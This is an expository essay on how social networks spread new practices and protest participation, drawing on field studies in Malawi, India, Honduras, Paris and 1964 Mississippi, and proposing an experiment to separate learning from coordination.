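*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) studied how pit planting, a method of sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water, spread through 200 villages in Malawi. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used the method the year before. It raised yields by an estimated 44 percent for farmers who learned it.

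Government advisers trained two farmers in each village. The researchers randomly divided the villages into four groups of 50, which differed only in how the two farmers were selected:

- In the first group, the advisers chose them as they normally would.
- In the second, both farmers were central in the village network. Simulations favoured such pairs if most people need two informed contacts.
- In the third, usually only one was central. Simulations favoured these pairs if one informed contact is enough.
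- In the fourth, the researchers used the distance between homes as a cheap substitute for network data. This mostly selected people who were not central.

The table shows estimates for farmers the advisers had not trained. The figures for the third year cover 141 of the villages.

| Trained farmers | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Year 3 | Other farmers who adopted, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
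| Advisers' choice | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Two central farmers | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| One central, one less so | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Selected by location | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

When the advisers chose, 46 percent of villages still had no other adopter in the third year. Chance could explain part of this, because the survey covered only about 24 randomly chosen farmers per village. But if 7.5 percent of farmers had adopted in every village, only about 15 percent of samples of 24 would include no adopters. The method had probably failed to spread in many of these villages.

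Two central farmers were significantly better at getting adoption started than farmers chosen by the advisers. They were not significantly better than one central farmer and one less central one, the most important comparison for testing whether people need two contacts. The exception was in villages where pit planting was least familiar, where adoption in the third year was about 6 percentage points higher with two central farmers.

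#### Comparing people in the same position

Beaman and colleagues also compared farmers who had different numbers of trained contacts. Farmers who know both trained people tend to be well connected, which might make them quicker to adopt. To account for this, the researchers worked out whom each of their three methods would have selected in every village. This let them compare a farmer who knew two trained people with a farmer elsewhere who knew two equally well-placed people without the training.

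| | No trained farmer within two steps | Effect of knowing one | Effect of knowing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of pit planting, year 1 | 22% | +0.2 points | +8.4 points |
| Knew how to do it, year 1 | 6% | +1.7 points | +6.2 points |
| Used it, year 2 | 4% | +1.2 points | +3.9 points |

Having two trained contacts rather than one made farmers significantly more likely to have heard of pit planting, but not significantly more likely to use it (p = 0.16). A second contact would help even if one were enough, since it gives farmers another chance to hear about the method. The better evidence for a threshold is that having one trained contact made almost no difference to whether farmers had heard of it.

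The researchers explain this without assuming a payoff from matching neighbours. Learning a new method takes time, and asking about it can reveal ignorance. A farmer who expects that one person's experience won't change her mind has no reason to ask about it, but she might ask if two people have tried the method. So the fact that people adopt only after several neighbours have doesn't show that they gain from matching them.

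The results also cast doubt on the leading model's assumption that a single look at a neighbour's payoff reveals which action is better. Harvests vary for many reasons, so one good harvest is weak evidence for a planting method.

### When several ties join the same two people

Ann may get advice from Ben, borrow money from him and visit him at home, or she may go to a different person for each. Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion*, study how this overlap affects the spread of information. They use an earlier experiment in 68 Indian villages, where researchers told three or five randomly chosen people about a promotion. Anyone who phoned to register had a chance to win cash or a mobile phone, and one person's entry did not reduce another's chance. On average, about nine households per village registered.

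News spread further when it started with people well placed to pass it on, and some kinds of tie predicted this better than others. When the starting group was one standard deviation better placed in the advice network, about 6.4 more households registered. The increase was 5.5 households for ties based on borrowing kerosene or rice, 4.3 for social visits, and a statistically insignificant 1.2 for belonging to the same subcaste.

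The researchers measured each household's overlap by calculating what share of all the kinds of tie it had with each neighbour, then averaging these shares across neighbours. If Ann both visits Ben and advises him but only visits Cara, her score for these two kinds of tie is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the starting group's position brought 0.052 more calls per household in villages with below-median overlap, but only 0.013 more in the other villages.

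The study randomized who first heard the news, but not how much overlap their villages had, so something else about those villages may explain the difference. Overlap also made no significant difference when those first people had only average positions in the network.

#### Why overlap can help or hurt

The paper also offers a theory. Suppose Ann has three links, each of which can bring her a message from an informed neighbour. The links may lead to three different people, or two may lead to the same person. The table shows her chance of adopting if every link works independently.

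| Messages needed | Where the links lead | 20% of neighbours informed, links work half the time | 90% informed, links work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two people | 23.5% | 97.9% |
| One | Three people | 27.1% | 99.3% |
| Two | Two people | 6.0% | 86.0% |
| Two | Three people | 2.8% | 90.5% |

If one message is enough, Ann does better with three different contacts, because there is a higher chance that at least one of them is informed. If she needs two messages, overlap helps when few people are informed, because a single informed neighbour can send both. Different contacts are better once most people are informed. The promotion fits the one-message case best, because people only had to hear about it.

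Overlap helps in the way the theory describes only if repetition by the same person is persuasive. Under Centola and Macy's definition of complex contagion, Ann needs to see two different neighbours adopt, so hearing twice from Ben would not count. It also would not count if she wanted independent evidence, because Ben's second message would add nothing to his first.

#### Close friends as bridges

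In *Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks* (2025), Shi, Airoldi and Christakis mapped 11 kinds of tie in 110 Honduran villages, where health workers had visited randomly chosen households for 22 months to advise on pregnancy and child care. The researchers then looked at what other villagers knew.

If all ties between closest friends disappeared, about 35 percent of connected pairs of people would have a longer route between them, or none. Removing any other kind of tie would affect fewer pairs. This is surprising if strong ties stay within small circles, as Granovetter supposed. The result is partly due to the survey, which did not let people name a parent, partner or sibling as a closest friend. Still, it shows that close ties can connect distant parts of a village.

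Shi and colleagues estimate that without the routes through closest friends, correct knowledge about one infant-feeding practice would have been up to 1.16 percentage points lower, or about 179 of 15,398 people. Ties for health advice also had substantial effects. Ties between people who spent free time together had almost no effect, although they were about as important as health-advice ties for connecting the village. So what people talk about seems to matter as well as whom they can reach.

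To test whether similarity explained the result, the researchers used the direction of the ties. If Ann names Ben as a friend but he doesn't name her, he probably influences her more than she influences him, but their similarity is the same in both directions. When the researchers reversed the ties, the estimate fell from 1.16 points to 0.15. This suggests that similarity is not the whole explanation, but doesn't rule similarity out, because people may name friends they want to resemble. The researchers also focused on the three outcomes, out of many, that showed the clearest signs of spreading, and do not claim to have measured the causal effect of each kind of tie.

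### Protest and the company of friends

Protests are usually more effective when more people come, and attending with friends is more pleasant and often safer. In *Social Networks and Protest Participation*, Larson, Nagler and colleagues (2019) studied the Paris march that followed the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They identified 764 Twitter users whose location data placed them at the march and compared them with 764 who used the same hashtags elsewhere in Paris. They then collected the accounts these users followed, and the accounts those accounts followed, nearly 130 million in all.

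About 60 percent of the protesters had a tie to another protester in the sample, according to *You’re More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too* (2020), a summary by the authors' research centre, CSMaP. Fewer than 20 percent of the comparison group had a tie to someone else in that group. Protesters were also more likely to follow each other and to belong to triangles, which fits Chwe's theory that people find it easier to act together when their contacts know each other.

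This evidence doesn't fully support the summary's title. People who attend the same concert would probably also have more ties to each other than people who stayed at home, even if nobody had persuaded anyone to go. Comparing how many people in each group followed someone at the march would be more informative. Even then, friends might have gone because they had the same politics.

The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to the 1964 Freedom Summer project, which recruited volunteers, many of them students, for dangerous civil rights work in Mississippi. All the applicants had at least said they wanted to take part. Application forms survive for 720 who went and 241 who withdrew. Those who went had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. They also belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work before.

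In his 1988 book on the project, McAdam wrote that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than those who withdrew (quoted in Milan, 2017, *Activism and social linkages*). This makes it less likely that they went simply because they cared more. But their greater experience could explain both why they went and why they knew other activists. A close friend could have made someone more likely to go by giving reliable information about the risks, making the trip more bearable, or making it embarrassing to withdraw.

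Surveys of first-year college students do more to rule out similarity between peers as an explanation. Students were more likely to protest if many of their classmates had expected to, even after researchers controlled for how alike each college's students were on arrival. The odds of protesting were almost twice as high at colleges at the 90th percentile of expected protest as at those at the 10th. Students who switched colleges showed no such effect, as one would expect if the effect came from the people around them. But the surveys still don't separate the effect of information from that of matching payoffs, since classmates can both explain a cause and keep a student company on a march.

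### Separating information from matching

An experiment can separate learning from coordination by varying them independently. Suppose Ann shares files only with Ben. She has no idea which program is better, but his choice is right three times in four. If she learns that he has chosen the new program, her expected material gain from switching is 0.5. But her matching payoff depends on which program he actually uses, and the firm can assign that by lottery.

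| What happens before Ann chooses | Her expected gain from switching |
|---|---|
| Ben keeps the old program, and she learns nothing about his preference | −τ |
| Ben chooses the new program but loses the lottery, so he can't use it | 0.5 − τ |
| The lottery gives Ben the new program without asking him | τ |
| Ben chooses the new program and gets it | 0.5 + τ |

If people in Ann's position switch more often in the second situation than in the first, they are responding to information alone. If they switch more often in the third than in the first, they are responding to the matching payoff alone. They must choose before Ben tries the program, because his results would give them new information.

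Such a lottery is practical when someone else carries out people's choices, as a broker does for investors. It would be hard to use for a protest, where no one can stop a willing friend from attending. Researchers could instead change the value of matching, for example by making calls cheaper between people who use the same phone network. If they did this separately for close friends and acquaintances, they could also measure which kind of payoff each type of tie provides.

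### A large core and its outsiders

None of the field studies described here tests the prediction that a society adapts best when most people belong to one large core and a few weakly linked outsiders bring it news. The studies in Malawi and Honduras measured how far advice spread, not how well people adapted when the better option changed. The LinkedIn experiments changed people's ties but did not measure whether whole groups adapted when conditions changed.

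The closest comparison may be online protest. *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (Barberá, Wang et al., 2015) studies the many less active users who surround a small, committed core of protesters. In the star, by contrast, the core contains nearly everyone. Peripheral users help a protest by passing on the core's messages, while outsiders in the star are useful because some of them are still doing something else.

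A direct test would need a choice whose best option changes repeatedly, such as which maize variety to plant when rainfall varies by season. Researchers could randomly link some farming groups to a few outsiders who grow other varieties, and measure how often each group plants the best variety over several seasons. They would also have to check that the outsiders don't all adopt the group's variety.
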